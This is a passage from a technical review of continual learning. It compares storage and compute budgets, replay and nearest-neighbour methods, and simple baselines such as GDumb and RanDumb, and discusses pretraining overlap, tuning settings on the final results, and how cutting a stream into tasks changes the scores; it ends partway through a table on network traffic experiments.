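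In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) tested whether an old network provides a head start when storage is unlimited. They trained a network on 70 classes of CIFAR-100, then continued training it on all 100. It learned no faster than a new network with random weights and ended up less accurate.

Four changes helped. The researchers shrank the old weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise, penalized the distance from the original random weights, trained less often on the easiest and hardest old images, and lowered the learning rate sooner. Together, these changes matched the accuracy of retraining with 2.7 times less computation. Making every batch half old images and half new ones, a common practice in continual learning, did not help.

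*Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) studied memory sizes between a tiny buffer and a complete archive. On ten-task Split CIFAR-100, storing more images reduced forgetting but made the network worse at learning new classes. One reason is that old data take up a growing share of training. If a learner stores every image and samples uniformly from them, only a tenth of the images it trains on during the tenth task are new. Cho and colleagues argue that the network then stays close to its old weights instead of learning new features. Resetting the weights before each task restored its ability to learn but gave up the benefit of earlier training, so removing the storage limit does not by itself solve the problem.

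### Perfect memory and NP-hardness

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, derived two theoretical results about what a learner needs in order to avoid forgetting. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model, and let $S_t$ be the set of all weights that meet some standard on task $t$, such as an average error of at most $\varepsilon$. The learner sees one task at a time. It carries forward only its current weights and whatever additional information it chose to store. It is optimal if, after every task in every permitted sequence,

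$$\theta_t\in S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_t$$

so that its current weights are good enough for all tasks so far.

A small example shows why this requires memory. A model predicts $y=\theta x$ with a single weight and may be wrong by at most 0.5. The first task has one example, $x=1$ and $y=2$, so $\theta$ can be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. The second task has $x=1$ and $y=2.8$, which allows 2.3 to 3.3. Only values from 2.3 to 2.5 satisfy both tasks. If the learner stores only $\theta=2$ after the first task, it can compute from the second that $\theta$ must rise to at least 2.3, but not that it must stay at or below 2.5.

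If later tasks could single out any value in the range, the learner has to know the whole range. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. For every setting of the weights that remains acceptable, the learner must be able to reconstruct either that setting or one that no permitted task could distinguish from it. It doesn't have to store the raw data to do this; in the example, the two endpoints of the range are enough. The proof's main condition is that the permitted tasks are varied enough to single out each distinguishable solution.

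The second result concerns computation. An optimal learner must find weights in both the set acceptable for the old tasks and the set acceptable for the new one. This is at least as hard as deciding whether the two sets overlap. Knoblauch and colleagues argue that this decision is NP-hard if the sets can be arbitrary polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

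Their illustration is a linear model with a limit on its errors, where each example contributes two linear inequalities. This is unconvincing because a learner that has kept all the inequalities can find suitable weights in polynomial time by linear programming. Hardness is more plausible for neural networks, but finding the best weights for even a very small network is NP-hard in the worst case when all the data are available at once, and networks still learn well in practice.

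Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory result to explain why replay tends to beat weight penalties such as EWC. Stored examples help the learner roughly reconstruct the set of weights that are still acceptable, while a penalty relies on a strong assumption about that set's shape. If anything, this is an argument against tight storage limits. But the result does not show that 2,000 images are too few for any particular stream, because it covers the worst case over all permitted sequences and gives no guarantees for approximate solutions. It also assumes that the learner should do well on every past task, which is the wrong goal if old answers have become incorrect. The theorem also does not support the claim that unlimited storage makes the problem trivial, since a learner with all the data still has to find good weights.

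### Counting networks as well as images

At 3,072 bytes per CIFAR-100 image and four bytes per network weight, networks convert into images as follows:

| Stored item | Size | Equivalent in CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 463,504 weights | 1.9 MB | 603 |
| iCaRL's buffer | 6 MB | 2,000 |
| Network with about 11 million weights | 45 MB | about 14,500 |
| All training images | 154 MB | 50,000 |

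Methods that store no images can use far more memory than iCaRL's buffer. For a network with 11 million weights, LwF's copy of the old network takes up as much space as 29% of the training set. EWC's old weights and importance values take up about 90 MB, as much as about 29,000 images. A limit of 2,000 stored images therefore tightly restricts replay methods but doesn't restrict LwF or EWC.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, proposed counting networks and images in a single memory budget. They were mainly concerned with methods that save a separate network for each task and combine the features of all of them. After ten tasks, such a method has nine more networks than iCaRL. Even with the small network in the table, these nine take up as much memory as about 5,400 images. When Zhou and colleagues gave iCaRL the same extra memory for images, its average accuracy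 on CIFAR-100 rose from 62% to 70%.

They then compared methods over a range of budgets. With small budgets, the methods that save networks had to use smaller ones, and with large budgets, iCaRL and similar methods were given more images. Storing images worked better with a small budget, and storing networks worked better with a large one. Because the result depends on the budget, Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the area under the curve of accuracy against memory. They also proposed MEMO, which shares the network's early layers between tasks, since these change little, and adds new later layers for each task. The space saved can hold more images. LibContinual's memory budget follows the same idea but excludes the main network.

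How many stored images take up as much memory as a network depends on the size of the images. Networks for ImageNet usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels, each of which needs 150,528 bytes uncompressed. A ResNet-18, a common network of about 11 million weights, therefore takes up as much memory as only 297 images. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) calculates that the usual 20,000 stored ImageNet images take up about 3,010 MB, while the network takes up about 46 MB. Leaving networks out of the memory budget therefore distorts comparisons much more on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

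### What storage and training cost

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues estimated that storing CLOC's 39 million photographs would cost $83 at 2017 disk prices. Training a replay baseline once on the stream cost over $2,000 on a cloud server. A storage limit would have made economic sense in 1987, when the disks would have cost about $350 million.

Other estimates also put training well above storage:

| Source | Storage | Training |
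|---|---|---|
| Prabhu, Cai and colleagues | $83 for the CLOC photographs | Over $2,000 for one run |
| Cho and colleagues | Under $25 a month for a terabyte | Over $30 an hour for eight A100 processors |
| Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars | Disks for ImageNet-21K | About 50 times the cost of the disks |

These figures come from researchers who favour relaxing storage limits, and the figures leave out the costs of backing up the data and moving them to the processors. Some of the figures compare the price of a disk with the price of rented computing time, and these prices change. But storage would have to become many times more expensive to reverse the comparison. For a large model trained in a data centre, limiting computation is usually more important than limiting storage.

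### What happens under a compute budget

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) reversed the usual rules by letting learners keep every image but fixing the amount of computation for each step of the stream. One test began with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and added another 1.2 million from 1,000 new classes over 20 steps. The compute budget allowed a simple replay method 400 updates per step with 1,500 images each, or 600,000 images in all. By the fifth step, the method had stored 1.5 million images but could train on only 40% of them in that step.

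Methods that needed more computation per update got fewer updates. Distillation, for instance, has to run each image through the old network as well, so its allowance was 267 updates instead of 400. Methods that searched the archive for particularly useful images got 200. The experiments took over 1,500 hours of graphics processor time and covered three streams: the new ImageNet classes in groups, the same images in random order, and CGLM, a stream of 580,000 landmark photographs in time order. Average accuracies over the 20 steps, in per cent, were:

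| Stream | Simple replay | Replay with distillation (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes in groups | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| New ImageNet images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Landmark photographs in time order | 35.7 | 26.4 |

None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat simple replay with uniform or class-balanced sampling. Searching the archive for useful images lowered accuracy because the search used computation that could have gone into training. On the landmark stream, distillation finished 11.4 points behind with a budget of 40 updates per step, but only 3.9 points behind with 400, which suggests that much of its disadvantage came from limited computation. Splitting the stream into 50 or 200 steps with the same total budget did not change the result.

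The one-point differences on ImageNet are less reliable than they look. Running an image through a network takes about half as much computation as calculating the weight changes afterwards, so an ordinary update takes three units of computation and distillation adds one. By this count, distillation should have had 300 updates instead of 267. The gap on the landmark stream is probably too large for the missing updates to explain.

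The experiment was also a weak test of some methods. ER-ACE, for example, normally treats incoming and stored images differently, but in this test it treated all images as incoming, which made it nearly the same as ordinary training. Many of the other methods were designed to make up for a small buffer. The results show that they are a poor use of computation when storage is plentiful, not that they fail when the buffer is small.

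### A stream that does not wait

An online system has to keep making predictions while it trains. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) applies this condition to CLOC. The stream delivers 128 photographs at each step, whether or not the learner is ready. The learner predicts their locations and may then train on them. The stream runs at the speed of plain replay, which adds 128 stored photographs to the new ones and makes one update. A method that needs twice as much computation can train on only every second batch, and it makes its predictions with an older version of the model.

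The table gives online accuracy in per cent for two buffer sizes:

| Method | Computation relative to plain replay | 10,000 stored images | 40,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| ER-ACE | 1 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| LwF | 1.33 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | 2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| MIR | 2.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | 3 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| GSS | 6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |

RWalk is a weight penalty similar to EWC. MIR and GSS use computation to choose which old images to replay or store, and PoLRS trains three copies of the network to find a good learning rate. All four did worse with 40,000 stored images than plain replay did with 10,000, so speed mattered more on this stream than a fourfold difference in storage.

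Ghunaim and colleagues also checked whether the slower methods lost only because they missed data. They made plain replay skip the same batches and use the spare time for more updates on the data it did receive, and it still beat every other method. In another test, they slowed the stream so that each method could train on every batch. RWalk then beat plain replay, which would look like an improvement if computation were ignored, but it lost once replay could use the same amount of computation. With matched computation, replay also beat MIR by 11 points and GSS by 17.

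The score is online accuracy, so these results show little about how well the methods remember old photographs. A slow method might also be suitable when data arrive once a month. But for a fast stream, the test accounts for computing time, which a limit on stored images does not.

### More updates than training from scratch

Harun and colleagues compared how much computation several incremental methods use with how much it takes to train a network once on all of ImageNet. The incremental methods received the classes in ten groups of 100. An update is one calculation of weight changes for a single image. For accuracy, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

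| Method | Updates, millions | Storage, GB | Final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training once on all the data | 115.3 | 192.9 | 89.1 |
| REMIND | 58.8 | 2.1 | 79.4 |
| iCaRL | 79.9 | 22.3 | 44.0 |
| BiC | 119.9 | 22.3 | 73.2 |
| WA | 133.2 | 22.3 | 81.1 |
| Dynamically expandable representation | 213.2 | 22.7 | 82.9 |

BiC and WA extend iCaRL by correcting the output layer's bias towards new classes. Dynamically expandable representation adds a network for every group. It is unrelated to dark experience replay, although papers abbreviate both as DER. All three needed more updates than training from scratch, even though Harun and colleagues did not count the updates for the first group.

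The comparison is somewhat harsh on the incremental methods, because training once produces a model only at the end. An operator who wanted an up-to-date model after each group would have to retrain every time. With the same number of passes, this would take about 620 million updates for the last nine groups, nearly three times as many as dynamically expandable representation needs. The incremental methods save computation if the model has to stay current, but not if one final model is enough.

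The storage column also shows that the usual accounting leaves out some data. Officially, these methods keep 20,000 images, or about 3 GB. But all except REMIND also need every image of the current group on disk while they train, which adds about 19 GB. A learner with room for this much new data could use some of the space for old data instead. *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2025) treats the current data as a short-term memory and the replay buffer as a long-term one. In its experiments with equal budgets for total storage and computation, a small short-term memory often worked as well as a large one, or better.

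REMIND used the least computation and storage of the incremental methods and still came within four points of the most accurate one. It learns the network's early layers from the first group and then freezes them. After that, it stores compressed features instead of images and trains only the later layers.

### Adaptive Continual Memory

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues took the idea of fixed features further. Their method, Adaptive Continual Memory (ACM), keeps an entry for every example but stops training the network altogether. When a photograph arrives, a fixed network converts it into a list of 256 numbers. ACM searches its memory for the $k$ most similar lists and predicts their most common label. If $k=3$ and the closest entries are two photographs of Paris and one of London, it predicts Paris. It then receives the correct label and stores it with the new list, so the next prediction can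 use them.

Comparing each photograph with every earlier one would become too slow, so ACM uses an approximate search that links each entry to some of its neighbours. The search starts among a few widely spaced entries, moves from link to link towards the new photograph, and then continues among more closely spaced ones. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of entries, so doubling the memory adds only a small, constant amount of work. With tens of millions of entries, a search takes a few hundred comparisons and about five milliseconds, while the fixed network takes about ten milliseconds per photograph.

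The lists also take much less space than the photographs. At four bytes per number, each list needs about 1 kB, so all 39 million lists for CLOC would fit in about 40 GB, plus space for the links between them.

Prabhu, Cai and colleagues compared ACM with methods that update the whole network. Like ACM, these methods could keep every photograph and started from the same pre-trained network, but they could make only one ordinary update per batch. On later tests with held-out photographs from the past, ACM was about 20 points more accurate on both CLOC and CGLM. Its lead in online accuracy was 35 points on CGLM but only 5 on CLOC. The competing methods did about as well on CLOC as they had with 40,000 stored photographs in the real-time test, so extra storage helped them little without the computation to train on it.

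Part of ACM's lead in online accuracy may come from using new labels sooner. It learns after each photograph, while the competing methods learned in batches of 64 or 128. Learning sooner can help because neighbouring photographs often show the same place. It doesn't help on the test of past photographs, so ACM's 20-point lead there is better evidence. ACM also beat other methods with fixed features by 5 to 10 points on a version of the test designed to prevent learners from exploiting runs of identical labels.

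ACM hardly forgets in the usual sense, because new entries do not overwrite old ones. This becomes a disadvantage when the correct answers change, since outdated entries still affect its predictions. An operator could delete them, which is much easier than removing the influence of outdated data from a network's weights.

ACM's more serious limitation is that it does not learn new features. If its fixed network assigns nearly the same features to two classes, storing more examples will not separate them. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and Prabhu, Cai and colleagues trained a small additional network on the beginning of each stream to shorten the feature lists. This additional training alone raised online accuracy by more than 30 points for the type of network they used, so ACM depends heavily on having suitable features from the start. They leave updating the features to future work.

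## How much of the reported progress survives simple baselines and fair tuning?

Adaptive Continual Memory, which never updates its network, beat methods that do. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison a deliberate check, building a learner that leaves out some part of continual learning and running it on the usual tests. If it scores as well as the published methods, the missing part probably contributed little to their scores. A second kind of check keeps the published methods but changes how the experimenter chooses their settings.

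### GDumb: training on the buffer alone

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) proposed a method with two parts, a "greedy sampler" and a "dumb learner". The sampler fills a buffer of $k$ images while the stream runs. Each class has an equal share of the buffer, $k$ divided by the number of classes seen so far. The sampler stores an image if its class is new or has less than its share. If the buffer is full, it first deletes a random image from the class with the most stored images. It ignores all other images.

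For example, if the memory holds six images and the stream begins with cats, cats fill all six places. The first three dogs each replace a cat, and GDumb ignores further dogs. When horses arrive, two of them replace one cat and one dog. This procedure needs no task boundaries, but it favours the earliest images of each class, so it would work badly if cats looked different later in the stream.

No network trains while the stream runs. When someone asks for predictions, GDumb creates a network with random weights and trains it on the buffer alone. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania ran it with one fixed group of training settings on ten test set-ups taken from other papers. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

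| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | 500 | 45.8 | 40.0 (MIR) |
| Split CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 (MIR) |
| CIFAR-10, blurred boundaries, unequal classes | 500 | 45.8 | 29.6 (GSS) |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then one at a time (average over steps) | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 (PODNet) |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 2,000 | 24.1 | 46.9 (BiC) |

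With a buffer of 500 images, GDumb trains on only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A method that stores the same number of images but trains on the whole set should learn more. If it scores lower, its training on the rest of the stream helped less than starting from scratch on the buffer would have. A test with this outcome mostly measures how well a method uses a few hundred images, rather than how well it accumulates knowledge.

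Some of GDumb's lead may come from better training. It can pass over its buffer many times and uses CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, while its online competitors have to learn as the images arrive. In one comparison, training took 60 seconds for GDumb, 449 for A-GEM and 5,238 for GEM, even though GDumb ran on a slower graphics processor. But the 60 seconds covers a single training run, and an operator who needs predictions throughout the stream would have to retrain GDumb repeatedly.

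GDumb clearly loses to iCaRL in the last row of the table. Its memory of 2,000 images holds only 20 for each of the 100 classes, too few to train a good network. iCaRL reached 42.9% on the same test, so it evidently gained a great deal from training on images it later discarded. But iCaRL's average over all steps was 58.8% on this test and only 44.2% when the classes came one at a time after the first 50, 14 points behind GDumb. Whether the published methods looked useful therefore depended heavily on how the experimenter divided the classes.

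### RanDumb: random features

GDumb still learns features from its buffer. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed that step as well. Their method, RanDumb, stores no images and sees each one once. It draws random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ before the stream begins and never changes them. It then converts the pixels $x$ of each image into

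$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\cos(\omega_1^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_1^\top x),\ \dots,\ \cos(\omega_D^\top x),\ \sin(\omega_D^\top x)\right]$$

The dot product of two such lists is the average of $\cos(\omega_i^\top(x-y))$, because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$. If the vectors $\omega_i$ come from a suitable bell-shaped distribution, this average approximates $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, with a fixed scale $\gamma$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The random features therefore let a simple classifier use this measure of pixel similarity.

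RanDumb keeps a running average $\mu_c$ of the features of each class and one matrix $S$, which records how the features vary together. It assigns a new image to the class with the smallest value of

$$(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives less weight to differences in directions where the features vary a lot. In practice, RanDumb adds a small constant to $S$ to keep the calculation stable.

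The table shows final accuracy (%) when classes arrive one at a time. PEC trains a separate small network for each class, and miniImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| iCaRL | 500 | 83.1 | 37.8 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
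| GDumb | 500 | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | All | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

The only method to beat RanDumb was PEC, on CIFAR-10. The random features do not explain the whole lead, because RanDumb also uses a different classifier from the replay methods. When Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues applied that classifier directly to the pixels, it scored 19.0% on CIFAR-100, better than plain replay with 500 stored images.

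The bottom row may be the most important. A network that saw shuffled data only once reached 33.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with RanDumb's 28.6%, so preventing all forgetting would have gained little over RanDumb. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that such tests are too constrained for studying how networks learn features. They say RanDumb closes 70–90% of the gap to joint training, but their figures are RanDumb's accuracy divided by that of joint training, which supports only a weaker claim. An accuracy of 28.6% would be useless in most applications, but it shows how little the networks in this test had learned. The result covers only single-pass learning and small buffers.

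### Class averages on pre-trained features

The equivalent check for pre-trained models is even simpler. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, kept a vision transformer fixed, averaged its features for each class, and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest average. They compared this with L2P, which learns prompts for the same transformer. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

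| Test | Class averages | L2P | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 90.9 |
| CORe50 | 83.2 | 78.3 | – |
| Five datasets | 79.8 | 81.1 | 93.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 55.6 | 61.6 | 79.1 |

CORe50 shows the same 50 objects in changing surroundings, so it is a domain-incremental test. A classifier based on averages ends up the same whether the stream is shuffled or split into tasks, because an average does not depend on the order in which its terms arrive. It therefore cannot forget in the usual sense. On Split CIFAR-100, it matched a method designed to prevent forgetting.

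*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on VTAB, a varied collection of image datasets. Classifying by class averages, with no training on the new data, beat L2P and DualPrompt by about five points.

Prompt methods are meant to choose different prompts for different images, so that learning about dogs does not overwrite what the model learned about cars. In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the chosen prompts were, on a scale where 100 means every image gets the same ones. The prompt method L2P scored 97 on CIFAR-100, and using the same prompts for every image raised its accuracy slightly, from 85.0% to 86.5%. The accuracy of CODA-Prompt, another prompt method, fell from 86.2% to 79.8% when a network already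 trained on the entire stream helped choose the prompts, even though this should have been the ideal way to choose them.

Thede and colleagues then built OnlyPrompt, which learns a single prompt for all images. It averaged 69.4% over nine datasets with fewer than 1,000 prompt parameters. L2P averaged 65.8% with 46,000, and the best of the more complicated methods averaged 69.3% with 384,000. Thede and colleagues attribute the success of prompt methods mainly to changing very few parameters, which limits both learning and forgetting.

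### How pre-training changes what a test measures

In a class-incremental test, each new class is supposed to be new to the learner, but a pre-trained network may have already seen thousands of pictures of it. *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) found that an unmodified CLIP model, with no further training and given only the class names, outperformed the leading continual learning methods of the time. The paper also warns that CLIP might have seen some of the test classes during pre-training.

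The overlap is easier to check for ImageNet. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (2023) reports that 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are the same as or similar to classes in CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet. L2P did extremely well after pre-training on all of ImageNet, but much worse when those 389 classes were left out. Outside continual learning, *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found evidence that a model does better on test images when its pre-training data include near-identical copies of them.

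Class overlap explains only part of the benefit of pre-training, because features learned from other classes help too. In *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), pre-training without the 389 overlapping classes still raised the final accuracy of DER++ from 46.9% to 66.9%, and that of PASS, a method that stores no images, from 32.4% to 68.3%. PASS was 14 points behind DER++ without pre-training but slightly ahead with it, so a ranking of methods trained from scratch may not hold once they all start from the same pre-trained network.

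For a pre-trained model, a test like Split CIFAR-100 mostly measures how well existing features separate the classes and how much later training damages those features. This may be what someone adapting a pre-trained model wants to know, but it provides little evidence that a method can build up new features over time. Zhou, Cai and colleagues consider tests based on ImageNet unsuitable for pre-trained models and recommend four others that differ more from the pre-training data.

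### Do networks keep learning features?

Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, directly tested whether networks trained from scratch keep learning. Their networks first learned 500 ImageNet classes together, then five more groups of 100. The methods could store 20 images per old class. After each stage, Kim and Han froze the features and trained a new output layer on the complete ImageNet training set. They deliberately broke the rules of continual learning so that every network would have a well-trained output layer, and any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the features.

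The first two columns show accuracy on all 1,000 classes with the new output layer, and the last shows the method's ordinary final accuracy, all in per cent.

| Method | Features after 500 classes | Features after 1,000 classes | Ordinary final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 60.4 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | 17.2 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | 41.0 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | 43.3 |
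| PODNet | 62.9 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 59.0 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| Dynamically expandable representation | 60.0 | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | 60.4 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

Joint training improved the features by more than ten points, so the second 500 classes contained plenty to learn. Plain replay and iCaRL lost much of their initial feature quality. The next five methods avoided this loss but gained at most one point, so they had nearly stopped learning features after the first task. Their ordinary accuracies still range from 41.0% to 59.8%. Since their features are almost equally good, most of that range must come from how well their output layers work.

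Kim and Han then froze the network after the first 500 classes and trained only a new part of the output layer for each later group. This baseline stored no old images and needed about ten passes over each group, compared with the usual 90 to 120. It reached 60.5%, more than every published method in the table except dynamically expandable representation. (SSIL's figures come from a different class order, so its comparison with the others is less exact.)

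Starting with half of the classes favours a frozen network because it has already learned good general features from them. Kim and Han accept that this may partly explain the lack of learning. However, this setup was a common test in the field, and a method that had stopped learning features could still achieve the best reported result on it.

### Tuning with knowledge of the future

All these methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the strength $\lambda$ of EWC's penalty. According to *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (Cha and Cho, 2024), experimenters usually run the whole sequence of tasks many times with different settings, pick the ones that work best, and report the result on that same sequence. In many papers, they even use the test images to choose the settings.

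Tuning a hyperparameter on final accuracy uses information from tasks the learner has not yet seen. Suppose an experimenter tries $\lambda=1$, 10 and 100, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge, and gets final accuracies of 40%, 55% and 48% after ten tasks. Reporting 55% assumes that 10 would have been chosen before the second task began. At that point, 1 might have looked best, because there was little old knowledge to protect. The right value depends on how many tasks are still to come and how much they conflict, which cannot be known in advance in real use. Repeated runs also require the data from every task, even if the method itself may store only 2,000 images.

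Cha and Cho separated tuning from evaluation. For each method, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and ran each one with five class orders. They chose the combination with the best balance of final and average accuracy, then applied it unchanged to different classes or a different dataset, again with five class orders. The number of tasks and classes per task stayed the same. The study covered nine methods trained from scratch and six that used pre-trained networks, in more than 8,000 experiments.

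One comparison used 100 ImageNet classes for tuning and 100 others for evaluation, both in ten tasks. The methods appear roughly in order of publication, with accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Final, tuning classes | Final, new classes | Average over tasks, tuning classes | Average over tasks, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8 | 44.3 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| iCaRL | 42.6 | 42.4 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
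| BiC | 54.2 | 58.8 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| WA | 54.7 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| PODNet | 55.4 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Dynamically expandable representation | 63.3 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 58.4 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| MEMO | 57.9 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 71.4 |

The new classes were easier for most methods, so the ranking is more informative than the change in any one score. The FOSTER and MEMO papers reported small improvements over dynamically expandable representation, but both methods finished more than eight points behind it in this test. A ninth method, BEEF, could not complete the test because its training loss broke down for some random seeds. Cha and Cho conclude that most leading methods fail to reproduce their reported performance.

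Their description of the newest methods as clearly worse than WA, BiC and PODNet is too strong. It fits FOSTER's average accuracy, but both FOSTER and MEMO had higher final accuracy than all three older methods. FOSTER and MEMO also trailed dynamically expandable representation by about five points of final accuracy on the classes used for tuning, so poor transfer of settings cannot explain their whole shortfall. In a six-task version, BEEF nearly matched the leader, with 75.1% against 75.8%.

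The pre-trained methods provide a cleaner example. Cha and Cho tested them on the same half of ImageNet-R after tuning them either on photographs of birds or on the other half of ImageNet-R. APER, by Zhou, Cai and colleagues, fine-tunes the network on the first task only and then uses class averages. EASE adds a small trainable module for every task. Final accuracies over ten tasks, in per cent, were:

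| Method | Tuned on birds | Tuned on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CODA-Prompt | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| APER | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| RanPAC | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| EASE | 63.4 | 78.3 |

EASE is the second best of these methods when tuned on the test dataset and the worst when tuned on bird photographs. A paper that tuned it on the test dataset would show a clear improvement over APER, but an operator with only bird photographs for tuning would be better off with APER, which is older and simpler. RanPAC did well in both cases but was unstable elsewhere. In one 20-task test on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, its final accuracy averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

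Thirty random trials cover a smaller share of the possible combinations when a method has many settings, which may have put FOSTER at a disadvantage. However, the procedure is lenient in that the experimenter still knows how many tasks to expect. Cha and Cho did not test streams of unpredictable length or composition.

### Where training on the stream still pays

If a baseline wins on a small test, the test does not require the ability it was meant to measure, but the methods the baseline beats may still be useful on other data. *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2024) calls it unfair to compare frozen pre-trained networks with methods that start from scratch, and argues that specialized data unlike the pre-training images require a network that keeps changing.

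Some evidence supports this defence. Thede and colleagues compared class averages with a version of OnlyPrompt that trained throughout the stream. OnlyPrompt scored higher on seven of nine datasets, including ImageNet-R (72.1% to 53.3%) and DomainNet (66.4% to 45.2%), which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles. Class averages scored higher on bird species and on OmniBenchmark, where the tasks contain closely related classes such as swans and ducks. Thede and colleagues attribute OnlyPrompt's lower scores on these two datasets to an output layer that is too confident about recent classes. The comparison is good evidence for continued training but weaker evidence for elaborate methods, since OnlyPrompt is itself a simple baseline.

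Later methods have also beaten some baselines. OnPro, which combines replay with heavy image augmentation and learns by comparing images with one another, reached 57.8% on Split CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images, while GDumb reached 23.3% with the same number. However, OnPro beat RanDumb by only about two points, and it scored six points below RanDumb on CIFAR-100.

RanPAC improves on plain class averages, scoring 87.0% against 80.7% on CIFAR-100 and 69.8% against 53.3% on ImageNet-R in the tests by Thede and colleagues. But it is largely a refinement of the same baseline, since it adapts the network on the first task at most. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) calls such methods promising because they avoid forgetting by not updating the network.

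Among methods that keep learning features, dynamically expandable representation has the strongest record. It beat the frozen baseline of Kim and Han and kept its lead in most of Cha and Cho's tests without pre-training. Its weakness is that it adds a complete new network for every task. Kim and Han instead shared the early layers between tasks, as MEMO does, which cut the computation per prediction by up to 65% and raised final accuracy from 63.8% to 64.7%.

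## How should a learner be scored when the stream has no natural tasks?

An experimenter can still compute a forgetting score for a stream without natural tasks by cutting it into segments and treating each one as a task, but the score then depends on where the cuts fall. Suppose a model learns continuously for four weeks, with the same amount of data each week. It scores 90% on each week's data at the end of that week, 60% one week later, and 50% after two weeks or more.

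With one-week tasks, accuracy on the first three tasks drops by 40, 40 and 30 points by the end, so mean forgetting is 36.7 points. With two-week tasks, the experimenter first tests the model at the end of week 2, when it scores 60% on week 1 and 90% on week 2, or 75% on the whole task. At the end of week 4 it scores 50% on each of those weeks, so measured forgetting is 25 points, which leaves out the forgetting that happened within the task. Final average accuracy is 62.5% in both cases, because the model made the same predictions.

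### One stream, three cuts

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, tested the effect of how a stream is cut into tasks, using 40 weeks of network traffic from a Czech internet provider. A model predicted one traffic measurement for 100 internet addresses, ten minutes ahead, from the previous two days of data. The researchers cut the stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days and kept the stream, the model and the training budget the same. Each length is two days longer than a whole number of weeks, so in all three versions each task starts two weekdays later than the one before.

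The table shows the average squared error at the end and forgetting, both multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting here is the rise in a task's error from its lowest earlier value, so a negative number means the task's error was lowest at the end.

| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
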